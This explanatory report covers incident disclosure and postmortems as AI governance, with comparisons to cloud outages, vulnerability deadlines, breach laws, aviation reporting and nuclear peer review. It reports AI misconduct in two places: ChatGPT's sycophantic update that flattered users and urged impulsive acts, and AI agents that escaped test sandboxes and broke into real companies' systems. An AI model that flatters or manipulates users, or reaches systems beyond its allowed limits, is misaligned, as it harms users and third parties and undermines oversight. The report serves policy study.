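# Publishing incident reports and postmortems as a way to govern AI systems

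## What incident disclosure is and what it is meant to do

Incident disclosure means telling others when an AI system has done something its developer or operator did not intend. The developer may tell the people affected, a government office, rival companies or the public, and may or may not explain the cause. Software engineers, airlines and hospitals had similar practices long before AI companies did, and AI companies have borrowed much of their vocabulary.

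OpenAI's response to a faulty ChatGPT update in April 2025 shows what such a disclosure looks like. On Thursday 24 April, the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model that then ran the chatbot, and it finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot before the user's first message, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI then published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was brief and put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at 500 million. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May with a dated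 timeline, a description of how the company trains and tests its models, the reasons its reviewers had let the update through, and a list of planned changes. The programmer Simon Willison had found the first post "relatively thin", but in a blog note also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) likened the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

The old model was back by 2 May, so the long explanation could not have protected anyone from that week's flattery. Any good it did came later and less directly.

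### The basic terms

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits its developer or operator had set. The April update fits the second part of that definition. OpenAI had already published the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it has an entire section against sycophancy. It is less clear whether the update harmed anyone. OpenAI named mental health and emotional over-reliance as concerns but described no injured user. That uncertainty matters because *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that most policy definitions cover only harm that has already happened.

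A near miss is an event that caused no incident but could foreseeably have led to one. Before OpenAI launched the update, some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. If the company had held the update back for that reason, the episode would have been a near miss, and the public might well never have heard of it.

A postmortem is a written account of an incident that gives the timeline, the effects, the causes and the corrective actions. Software companies made the format standard, and a widely used description of it is Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on how the company's engineers handle outages. The causes are identified through a root cause analysis, which traces an incident back to the conditions without which it would not have happened. For the April update, these included several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and the lack of any pre-release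 test for sycophancy. Google's engineers keep the analysis blameless, meaning that they look for faults in the system and do not punish people for honest mistakes, because people who expect punishment hide problems and the organisation then can't fix them. A postmortem need not be public, and Google's engineers mostly circulate theirs inside the company.

Post-training is the stage in which a developer shapes how a model answers, after the model has learned from a large body of data. The model first imitates sample answers. It then practises on prompts while a scoring system rates its answers, and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An agent is a model with software that gives it tools, so it can pursue a goal through a series of actions instead of only replying. Developers often evaluate agents in a sandbox,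 a computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions away from real systems.

AI agents have brought their own class of incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US technical standards and computer security agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that breach its operator's limits or oversight. (The agencies write "super intelligence" for AI.) The definition includes cases where an agent oversteps inside its developer's own network without affecting any outsider, but not cases where it follows instructions planted by an attacker, since somebody did instruct it.

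The main alternative to disclosure is a gate, which is a test, review or approval that a model must pass before its developer releases or uses it. Gates apply before anything has gone wrong and can catch only the problems their designers thought to check for. OpenAI had gates in April 2025 but none for sycophancy. On 2 May it announced changes that included treating problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a launch.

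### Notification, reporting and publication

The word "disclosure" covers three acts that reach different people at different times. Notification means telling the people or organisations that an incident affected. They need details quickly, such as which of their systems the agent entered and when. Reporting means telling a government body or a shared industry body, often in confidence. These bodies can receive technical details and trade secrets that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to make public, and the law may set a deadline for reporting. Publication means making an account available to everyone, and it tends to come last and omit the most detail.

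NIST, NSA and CISA list coordinating with affected parties, notifying government, and sharing information publicly as three separate practices. Official usage is not settled, and "notify" often means what others call reporting. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, made a further distinction at a workshop in May 2026, in slides available as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It described formal incident reporting as one-way communication from a company to an authority within a fixed period after an incident. It described information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments about weaknesses and threats, with the purpose of prevention. The Forum runs such an exchange and takes no part in mandatory reporting. It advised against designing exchanges that accidentally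 trigger legal reporting duties, presumably because companies would then share less.

A company can notify the affected parties, publish an account of an incident or report it to a government without doing the other two. In May 2026 Google's Gemini model gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real companies during a security test run by an outside firm, Irregular. Google said nothing about it in public until 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported the story. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, noted that Google had been one of the only AI developers yet to disclose such a lapse. Google then said that it had ensured the three companies knew, that the incidents had done them no damage, and that it did not regard the model as misaligned, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).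 So Google had notified the companies without publishing an account of the incidents. Xinhua mentions no report to any government, so it is unclear whether Google made one.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, handled a similar discovery differently. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it found three break-ins of its own in July 2026, told the companies concerned on a Monday and published a blog post that Thursday. Each company learned that it had been a target, but the public learned only that there were three, because Anthropic declined to name them.

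With a consumer product, notifying the people affected is harder to separate from informing the public. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI had no short list of affected users to contact, so a public post was about the only way to reach everyone the model had flattered.

### Detection comes first

A company can disclose only the incidents it knows about. Anthropic searched its old test records only because OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident the week before. Until then, neither Anthropic nor the companies its models had broken into knew about the break-ins. If OpenAI had not disclosed its incident, Anthropic might have continued to believe, in good faith, that it had nothing to disclose.

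Nobody knows how many such incidents remain unfound. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reported that many researchers at the leading AI companies thought it possible that hundreds or even thousands of similar sandbox escapes had occurred that summer. This is an opinion, but the researchers were in a position to know how thin the monitoring was. Johnson also reported that Chris Painter, the president of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because the tests produce more records than people can read.

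Automated monitoring misses many incidents even in ordinary operation. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. The figure describes running services and doesn't carry over directly to agents in a sandbox, but it suggests that developers should make it easy for outsiders to submit complaints, as NIST, NSA and CISA recommend. Some harms are spread so thinly over so many users that they may never show up in the developer's own data, in which case users' reports are the only evidence. Near misses are even harder to catch, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI, whereas older high-risk industries routinely look for them.

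The number of incidents a company discloses is a poor measure of how safe it is, because a developer that monitors its systems well and reports incidents openly will look worse by that count than one that does neither.

### Four ways disclosure could reduce harm

When a developer notices an incident and tells someone, this could reduce harm in four ways: the developer corrects itself, other developers learn from the case, people at risk protect themselves, and the prospect of exposure makes companies more careful beforehand. These four ways depend on different conditions, and a disclosure that helps with one may do nothing for the others.

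Self-correction is the purpose of disclosure that depends least on publication. After the April update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to its testers' impressions and announce even subtle updates. It could have decided all of this in private, but publishing the promises allowed outsiders to check the company's later conduct against them. Correction works only if the developer has kept the evidence. Sidhu and colleagues include both technical logs and records of who approved what, because the fault may lie in a decision rather than in the software. The investigation must also go deep enough, and someone must carry out the repairs. Google's reviewers check draft postmortems for both, and the company's view is that a postmortem nobody reviews "might as well never have existed." Sidhu and colleagues similarly argue that collecting incident reports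 does not in itself reduce risk.

Anthropic's search of its records is the clearest example of one developer learning from another. By its own account, a competitor's disclosure led it to find three unnoticed break-ins in about a week. News of an incident may be enough to prompt such a search, but to repair a shared fault, engineers elsewhere need enough detail to recognise it in their own systems. Such overlap is common. Irregular had set up the tests in both the Anthropic and the Google cases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, notes that different developers' models often share a weakness, and that suppliers of training data and makers of applications may also need to hear of it. A confidential report to an authority helps other companies only if the authority passes the lesson on. Bommasani and colleagues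 suggest that agencies could circulate anonymised findings, but note that this takes staff. They cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents would cost CISA billions of dollars over ten years.

People at risk need an early warning more than a detailed one. A company that hears of a break-in can fix the weakness and look for damage without knowing how the model came to break in. OpenAI's first post gave few details, but after it a ChatGPT user who had acted on flattering advice could at least reconsider that advice. The warning has to reach people while they can still act. Notifying them directly works best, but a developer that doesn't know who they are has to publish the warning instead. Published details of an unfixed weakness can also help attackers, so Bommasani and colleagues recommend first notifying those who can fix it and releasing specifics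 more widely afterwards.

The effect of possible exposure is the hardest of the four to observe, because the evidence would be incidents that never happened. Bommasani and colleagues argue that when companies must publish their safety measures and risk assessments, and outsiders verify them, a company with weak safety practices will stand out, and competition will then raise standards. Applying this argument to incidents requires two more assumptions, that concealment is likely to fail and that its failure will harm the company. The Google case partly supports the first, since a newspaper made the story public. On the second, Bommasani and colleagues concede that transparency does not guarantee accountability or redress. Some scholars use the term "transparency washing" for companies releasing information without changing anything else.

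Fear of bad publicity can also lead a company to monitor less, or to decide that a doubtful event was not an incident. Bommasani and colleagues cite low compliance even with compulsory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. They conclude that reporting works better where those who report share the authority's interest in the problem, or where a safe harbour rule protects people who report in good faith from some penalties or legal uses of the report. The Future Society (2026), a policy organisation, listed the difficulty of creating incentives to disclose among the main points from its 2025 roundtable in Athens.

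Deterrence is in tension with blameless inquiry because it depends on fear, while a blameless inquiry gets at the truth by removing fear. The two can coexist in principle, since a company can be penalized for its failures without its engineers being punished. But an engineer's candid postmortem may be the best evidence against the company, which decides how candid the postmortem will be.

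## How software engineering and computer security disclose failures

Engineers at software companies write their frankest accounts of failures for colleagues, which lets them be candid with less exposure for the company. Customers get a more guarded account, if they get one at all.

### The blameless postmortem

At Google, postmortems are written by site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running. Each team decides in advance which events require one. According to Google, common triggers are user-visible downtime beyond a set threshold, any loss of data, intervention by an on-call engineer (such as undoing a release), a slow repair, and a monitoring failure, which usually means that a person noticed the problem before the software detected it. Others with a stake in an event can also request a postmortem. Setting the triggers beforehand presumably makes it harder to decide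 afterwards that an embarrassing event was too small to count.

The team drafts the postmortem where colleagues can add data and comments, and senior engineers then review it. Medrano Llama (2022), a Google engineer, has taught the format with an invented example in which a search service for Shakespeare's works fails for 66 minutes after scholars discover a new sonnet. The postmortem opens with the date, authors, status and a one-sentence summary. It then gives the impact (1.21 billion lost queries, no lost revenue) and the root causes (exceptional load combined with a software fault triggered by failed searches). A full postmortem also has a timeline, lessons learned and corrective actions.

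The status line in the example is "Complete, action items in progress", so the write-up can be finished before the repairs are. Each repair has an owner and an entry in the engineers' bug tracker, where it competes with their other work. The finished document goes into a repository. Google has added data fields to its template to look for faults that recur across its products.

Apart from the fear of punishment, a practical reason to leave out blame is that blaming someone repairs nothing. If an engineer released faulty code, the team can change the test that missed the fault or supply the information the engineer lacked. Google traces blameless postmortems to healthcare and aviation electronics. The practice is hard to sustain because a postmortem has to describe the actions that led to the incident, so Google openly rewards people for good behaviour. At a company-wide meeting in 2014, an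 engineer described how his release had taken down a critical service for four minutes. He had reversed it at once, and he received two bonuses from his peers and a round of applause. Google says blameless postmortems have also made its systems more reliable, but it bases this on its own experience and gives no figures.

### Google Cloud's report of June 2025

Google Cloud rents computing power to other companies. On 12 June 2025, many of its services began rejecting customers' requests worldwide. In a brief interim notice, Google Cloud (2025) reported three hours of errors, from 10:49 to 13:49 Pacific time, with most regions recovering within two hours. The company attributed the errors to an invalid automated update and promised a detailed report, which it published within two days.

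The longest part of that report explains the cause. Google had earlier changed the code of Service Control, a system that checks requests against each customer's quota. Engineers released the change one region at a time, a standard precaution, but the faulty part never ran during the release because only a certain kind of policy change would activate it. In the passage that Willison (2025) quoted, Google admitted that the code had no appropriate error handling and no feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on new code gradually. At about 10:45 on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields went into the database and spread to every region within seconds. Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region when it read the blank fields. Google wrote that testing would have caught the problem if the code had had a flag. Ventrata (2025), a customer, reposted this part of the report for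 its own clients.

The account describes the response minute by minute. Engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. They had a bypass for the failed check ready to roll out by about the 25th minute and in place by about the 40th, according to the timeline in BTW Media's *One policy every region*. One large American region took longer because its database was overloaded.

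Google's first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began. BTW Media attributes the delay to the status page's dependence on the cloud that had failed. For some fifty minutes, Google knew the cause but its customers had no official word of a problem. Customers could confirm the delay themselves. The *Incident Review* from GitLab, a software company that relies on Google Cloud, records attempts to reach Google's support staff, and then the status page "finally" acknowledging the incident at 18:49 UTC, exactly an hour after the errors began.

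Google still publishes such reports. A power failure hit its London region on 20 October 2026, and Google posted a full account 15 days later (Google Cloud, 2026).

### Why cloud companies publish

Google could not have hidden the June outage. Its customers were watching their own services fail, and silence would have left them to guess at the cause. Cloud contracts also commonly promise a partial refund if a service is available for less than a certain percentage of the month, so the provider has to account for downtime anyway. Rivals publish too. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) summarises the preliminary report Microsoft issued after its email service failed for most of a day in November 2026. Microsoft blamed a defect from a July repair, a surge in traffic, and nearly 14% of capacity being offline for an unrelated reason. It also admitted that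 its load tests had missed the defect, partly because they concentrated on weaker hardware.

AI developers are in the same position when a chatbot goes down, and nearly the same position when it starts flattering everyone, because users can see the change. Their position is very different when an agent breaks into another company during a test. The companies that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed, and only Anthropic held the records. Contracts don't help much either. Uptime is easy to measure, but there is no agreed measure of good judgement or of staying inside a sandbox, and a model that flatters users all month still counts as available. Pressure from rivals exists but is weak. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's, while Google kept quiet until a newspaper had the story. Outage reports are therefore a good precedent for failures that users can see, but a poor one for control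 incidents.

### Deadlines for security flaws

In computer security, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure makes flaws public even when customers can't see them. Whoever finds a vulnerability, a flaw in a product that an attacker could exploit, tells the vendor privately, gives it a fixed time to release a fix, and then publishes the details even if there is still no fix. Ninety days is a common limit, and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did much to popularise it.

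Supporters of the 90-day deadline argue that vendors without one delay fixing reported flaws, because a secret flaw does them little harm. Meanwhile, users remain exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw and can't work around a problem they don't know about. Opponents reply that 90 days is arbitrary. A web company can repair its own servers in an afternoon, but a flaw in a chip, or in a component that hundreds of products share, may take much longer than 90 days to fix, and publishing the details before then shows attackers how to exploit it while users have no defence. Even when the vendor meets the deadline, the fix protects only the people who have installed it. Project Zero has partly accepted this last point, and generally waits another 30 days before releasing technical details if the vendor meets the deadline. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how often attackers already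 know about a flaw that its finder believes to be secret, which nobody can observe well.

The deadline works because someone other than the vendor controls it. No outsider could have set one for Anthropic's break-ins. The practice applies better to weaknesses that outside researchers find in a model, although retraining a model is less predictable than correcting a line of code and may only partly fix the weakness.

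### Breach notification laws and their effects

Between 2003 and 2018, every US state adopted a breach notification law, which makes the organisation that lost the data responsible for disclosing the loss. A typical law requires the organisation to tell people promptly when an outsider has probably obtained their name together with something like a payment card or driving licence number. Some states require this only if harm is likely, while others require it whenever such data is lost. Legislators hoped that people who knew about a breach would protect themselves, for instance by blocking new credit in their name, and that companies would spend more on security to avoid having to notify people. Incident disclosure is supposed to reduce harm in these two ways, among others, and researchers have been able to measure both in the case of data breaches.

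*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) gives the best-known estimate, finding that data breach disclosure laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. The study used identity thefts that victims reported to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. States adopted the laws at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in states with a new law against the change elsewhere over the same period. A manuscript version, which used 800 observations (50 states over 16 half-years) and controlled for income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud, estimated a 5.7% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. The researchers valued the reduction at about $87 million a year.

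The estimate changed a good deal as the data grew. An earlier version, covering 2002 to 2007, found a reduction of only about 2%. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported this figure at the time in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* and took it as a sign that the laws had done little. Romanosky and colleagues also did not find that stricter laws worked better. One reason for the small effect may be that many people do nothing when they hear of a breach. In one survey the researchers cite, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach notification letters. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than a tenth of 163,000 people took up free credit monitoring.

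Later studies disagree about whether breach notification laws prevent breaches. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Greenwood and Vaaler, 2023) found no fall in the number or size of breaches, or in misuse of the data over the longer term. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (Kim, Wang and Wu, 2024) found a significant fall in breaches at the level of individual firms, and found that firms under the laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to repair weaknesses in their IT controls. Both studies compared states that adopted the laws early with states that adopted them later. Romanosky and colleagues had warned against judging the laws by the number of breaches, because a law that makes firms disclose breaches raises the count. That bias would hide a real improvement, so it casts more doubt on the finding of no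 fall than on the finding of a fall.

Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, may have found why the averages are so modest. The laws contain different provisions, and Kesari estimated each provision's effect. He compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states whose identity theft rates had moved similarly before the adoption.

| Provision | Average change in reported identity theft |
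|---|---|
| A state's first breach notification law | −5.6% |
| Firms must tell a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Firms must tell credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| The law sets a time limit | −9.3% |
| Consumers may sue | −3.4% |
| Encrypted data counts if the thief can decrypt it | −11.5% |
| No exemption for breaches that the firm judges low-risk | +4.9% |

Kesari suggests that regulators and credit agencies make better use of the information than the average consumer, though his method can't isolate the mechanism. The unexpected increase in the last row may mean that people who receive many letters about harmless breaches stop reading them, a danger critics had raised years before. These figures are averages, and for several provisions some states moved in the opposite direction. The percentages won't transfer to AI, where there is no equivalent of blocking new credit. But they are some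 evidence that reporting to a competent authority, with a time limit and a threshold, works better than telling everyone everything.

### What exposure costs a company

Disclosure can deter carelessness only if it harms the company that discloses. Romanosky and colleagues summarise several studies of share prices, in which the losses are small. One found that a company's shares fell by 0.6% on the day it disclosed a privacy breach, and that the effect was short-lived. Another found a significant fall only when someone had gained unauthorised access to confidential information. In a third, companies that had suffered a breach performed worse overall in the following year than companies that hadn't, but their sales grew more.

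Customers may not punish the company either. In 2014 criminals stole 56 million card numbers from the American retailer Home Depot, which apparently learned of the theft when a journalist broke the story. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, obtained 20 weeks of debit card sales at 302 of its stores. They compared the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, its main competitor, with the 114 that were farther away, reasoning that angry customers could switch more easily if a Lowe's was nearby. They found no evidence of lost revenue and concluded that the laws may be ineffective.

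The data don't fully support that conclusion. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero, but the margin of error was roughly 18% in either direction, so there could have been a serious loss. The estimate for store visits is more precise and rules out a drop of much more than 5%. Hydari and colleagues also cite a study of another retailer in which customers did spend less through the breached sales channel, although the effect faded. Fear of losing customers probably does give companies an incentive, but these results suggest that it is weak.

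### The securities rule

Since December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has required listed companies to inform shareholders of any "material" cyber incident by publishing a notice within four business days. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that the notice must cover the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely impact on the company.

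The four days run from the company's finding that the incident is material, so a company that takes three weeks to decide can publish almost a month after discovering the incident. The SEC expects a prompt decision, but the starting point still depends on the company's judgement. A case reported by Johnson (2026) in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* shows how much the starting point affects the delay. OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by the Australian government's social services agency in June 2026, and OpenAI learned of it in August. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it wrote to a general government inbox. A four-day limit counted from discovery would have required notice by the first days of September at the latest.

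Short deadlines also produce incomplete notices. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a vendor of filings data, cites River Financial Corp, which filed on 25 June 2026 and amended the notice three times in the next five weeks. Upbound Group used a different part of the form to disclose incidents that it considered "not material", and promised to reassess. Banking associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind the incident rule, and SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) asked the SEC to drop a companion rule as well. River Financial's filing suggests that the incident rule was still in use a year after the petition.

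The rule suits AI incidents poorly because its test is whether an incident matters to investors. A break-in by a developer's AI agent could seriously harm the victim but barely affect the developer's finances.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

All of these practices leave the company to explain its own failure. The United States briefly had an alternative in the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel modelled on the country's air crash investigators. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and its first members joined in February 2022. According to Hanson, it completed three reviews, covering a flaw in the widely used software Log4j, the hacking group Lapsus$, and an intrusion into the email of senior US officials through Microsoft's systems. In the last of these, published in April 2024, the board blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft, a judgement that a company's own report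 would be unlikely to contain.

The Cyber Safety Review Board had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies to cooperate. It could review only cases assigned by the president, the homeland security secretary or the head of CISA. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members, citing costs, while they were reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked campaign against American telephone networks. Some of the criticism of the board had substance, including a complaint from Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, that it had no mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest.

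The Cyber Safety Review Board's seats were still empty in November 2026, when Microsoft's email, American air traffic control and a classified intelligence network all failed within six days. In *Quo iisti CSRB?*, Rosenzweig (2026) called the official explanations "self-serving" but said they might be accurate. Outsiders had little way to check them without an independent investigator.

Two bills in Congress would create a successor. Johnson describes one from Senator Ed Markey for a five-member board that could subpoena witnesses and examine near misses but would not assign legal fault. It would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, so the break-ins at private companies that Anthropic disclosed might fall outside its scope. In November two House members, one from each party, proposed a board within CISA to investigate cyber and AI incidents. DiMolfetta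 (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported that lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use. Both board bills are in committee and will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

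## How aviation, nuclear power and medicine disclose failures

The Cyber Safety Review Board was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes. Aviation also has to learn from near-crashes, and for those it relies on a separate system in which pilots and others report their own mistakes.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early towards Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for passing such details to pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

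The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 and then asked NASA to run it. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognised that people would not trust a programme run by the body that could punish them. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976. Anyone can report to it, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics.

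The protection comes partly from how NASA handles the reports. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and may telephone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name, keeps no copy of it, removes identifying details from the account and destroys the original. The FAA has promised not to ask for reports, and NASA soon has nothing left that would identify anyone. However, NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

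The other protection is a limited immunity, set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
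- the pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days.

The returned strip is the proof. The ten days start from the violation, or from when the pilot knew or should have known of it. Unlike a company under the SEC's four-day rule, a pilot therefore gains no time by being slow to recognise a mistake.

NASA publishes anonymised reports in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter, and sends alerts to whoever could fix a hazard. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway's edge. NASA cannot order anyone to make such changes. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* acknowledges that the agency does not check whether the reports are true.

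People clearly trust ASRS. It received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000, for a total of over 2.3 million. It is harder to establish whether it has saved lives. NASA credits it with considerable influence on several reforms, including the 1981 rule against non-essential conversation in the cockpit at critical moments, but also says that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025), in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, go further and say that ASRS contributed to a 95% fall in commercial aviation deaths over two decades. But ASRS was already more than 25 years old when that period began, and aircraft, training and warning equipment were improving too, so we can't tell from the figure how much of the fall was due to reporting.

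### Warnings that nobody acted on

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Pilots and controllers had been reporting close calls there for years. Homendy (2026), chairwoman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that a reporting programme for airline pilots held 85 accounts of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and several other systems held further reports.

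Position data suggested a much larger problem. Helicopters and airplanes came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month. Many of these encounters were probably routine, since controllers there often let pilots keep clear of other aircraft by eye. But FAA software also flagged 874 events around the airport for review between June 2022 and May 2025, and the reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision. The reviewers were mostly checking for rule violations, and an encounter can be dangerous even when everyone follows the rules.

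After a near miss in 2013, a group of the airport's controllers proposed moving or closing the helicopter route where the 2025 collision later happened. They also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused, saying "hotspots" were for movement on the ground. Most helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft were setting off collision warnings in airliners. One operator changed its procedures once it found out.

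FlightGlobal quoted Homendy, the NTSB's chairwoman, as calling the FAA's failure to act "stronger than an oversight". The FAA lacked a process that turned repeated warnings into a decision. NASA's original reports are kept from the regulator, but the FAA had access to the anonymised accounts and to plenty of data of its own. Homendy also reported that the industry had no standard measure of when two aircraft are too close, which made it hard to compare airports or follow a trend. The NTSB recommended that the FAA define one, publish a database of close encounters and promptly notify the operators involved.

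### Independent investigation of crashes

The NTSB is independent of the FAA and of the companies it investigates. It must by law investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States and determine the probable cause. Under its "party system", it invites organisations whose products, staff or activities were involved to help establish the facts. The aircraft's manufacturer is usually among them, because few others understand the aircraft as well.

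Each participant in an NTSB investigation signs the *Certification of Party Representative*, which forbids parties to withhold any relevant information. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. Parties may propose conclusions, but the NTSB's staff do their own analysis, and the parties may not give opinions on the cause in public until the final report is out. A manufacturer gets the facts early so that it can begin any urgent repairs. AOPA's *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation* complains that pilots and their families are largely excluded and rarely see the wreckage before the manufacturer does.

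The Washington collision shows why physical evidence and recorders matter. The controller had told the helicopter crew that the airliner was "circling" to a different runway, and later told them to pass behind it. The helicopter's voice recorder showed that the crew heard neither the word "circling" nor the instruction to pass behind. Poor reception had cut out the first, and someone in the helicopter had blocked the second by pressing a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds. An investigator with only the controller's side of the exchange would probably have blamed the helicopter crew for ignoring a clear order.

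The NTSB's staff also simulated the flight with better equipment, and found that one available type would have first alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision. Almost a year after the crash, the board met in public and approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, as described in the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The board blamed the FAA and addressed 33 of the recommendations to it, although the FAA is by law a party to every NTSB aviation investigation.

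Congress has tried to keep these investigations separate from the question of who should pay. Under the U.S. Code, nobody may use any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages arising from the accident. AOPA says that courts may still hear the facts that investigators uncover, but people dispute what counts as fact and what counts as part of the report. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which a judge excluded a report although one side argued that the information was factual. Under the rule, victims can still sue and prove their case by other means, and the NTSB can state a cause without deciding a lawsuit.

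The NTSB can only recommend changes. For years it had urged wider use of equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft, but in November 2024 the FAA replied that it would not pursue further requirements at that time. After the collision, the NTSB called for closing the dangerous stretch of helicopter route whenever the nearby runway was in use, and three days later the FAA removed that stretch from its charts. The NTSB's influence comes largely from the quality and publicity of its work, and sometimes these are enough to bring change only after people have died. There is also no reliable measure of how many crashes the NTSB has prevented, for much the same reasons as with ASRS.

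### Peer pressure in nuclear power

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. By December, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry, and its 2011 report describes in unusual detail how INPO works.

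About 20 people inspect each plant every two years. Roughly a third are INPO's own staff, a third are on long-term loan from the industry, and a third come from other companies for that inspection alone. They spend two weeks at the plant watching people work, and the full inspection takes five or six weeks. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It posts lessons that might help other plants on a private website, without naming the inspected plant.

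Once a year, INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a private room and reads out every plant's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. A 5 means a shutdown, but no plant had received a 5 between the late 1980s and the commission's report. At a larger dinner, INPO announces only the plants that earned a 1.

The executives accept this partly because another company's accident could ruin them too. Three Mile Island damaged the whole industry's reputation, so each company had a reason to care how the others ran their reactors. The executives also can't easily dismiss the inspectors as ignorant officials, since many inspectors run similar plants themselves and INPO pays its own specialists industry salaries. Low grades cost money, because the industry's mutual insurer may look at the grades and charges well-rated plants less. A company that left INPO would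 probably lose its insurance.

INPO also has the regulator's backing. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy them, and their concerns prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to order a shutdown. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's restart plan, and several executives lost their jobs in 1988. Peer pressure worked slowly, and only with the help of a government order. The commission concluded that self-policing should supplement government oversight and never replace it.

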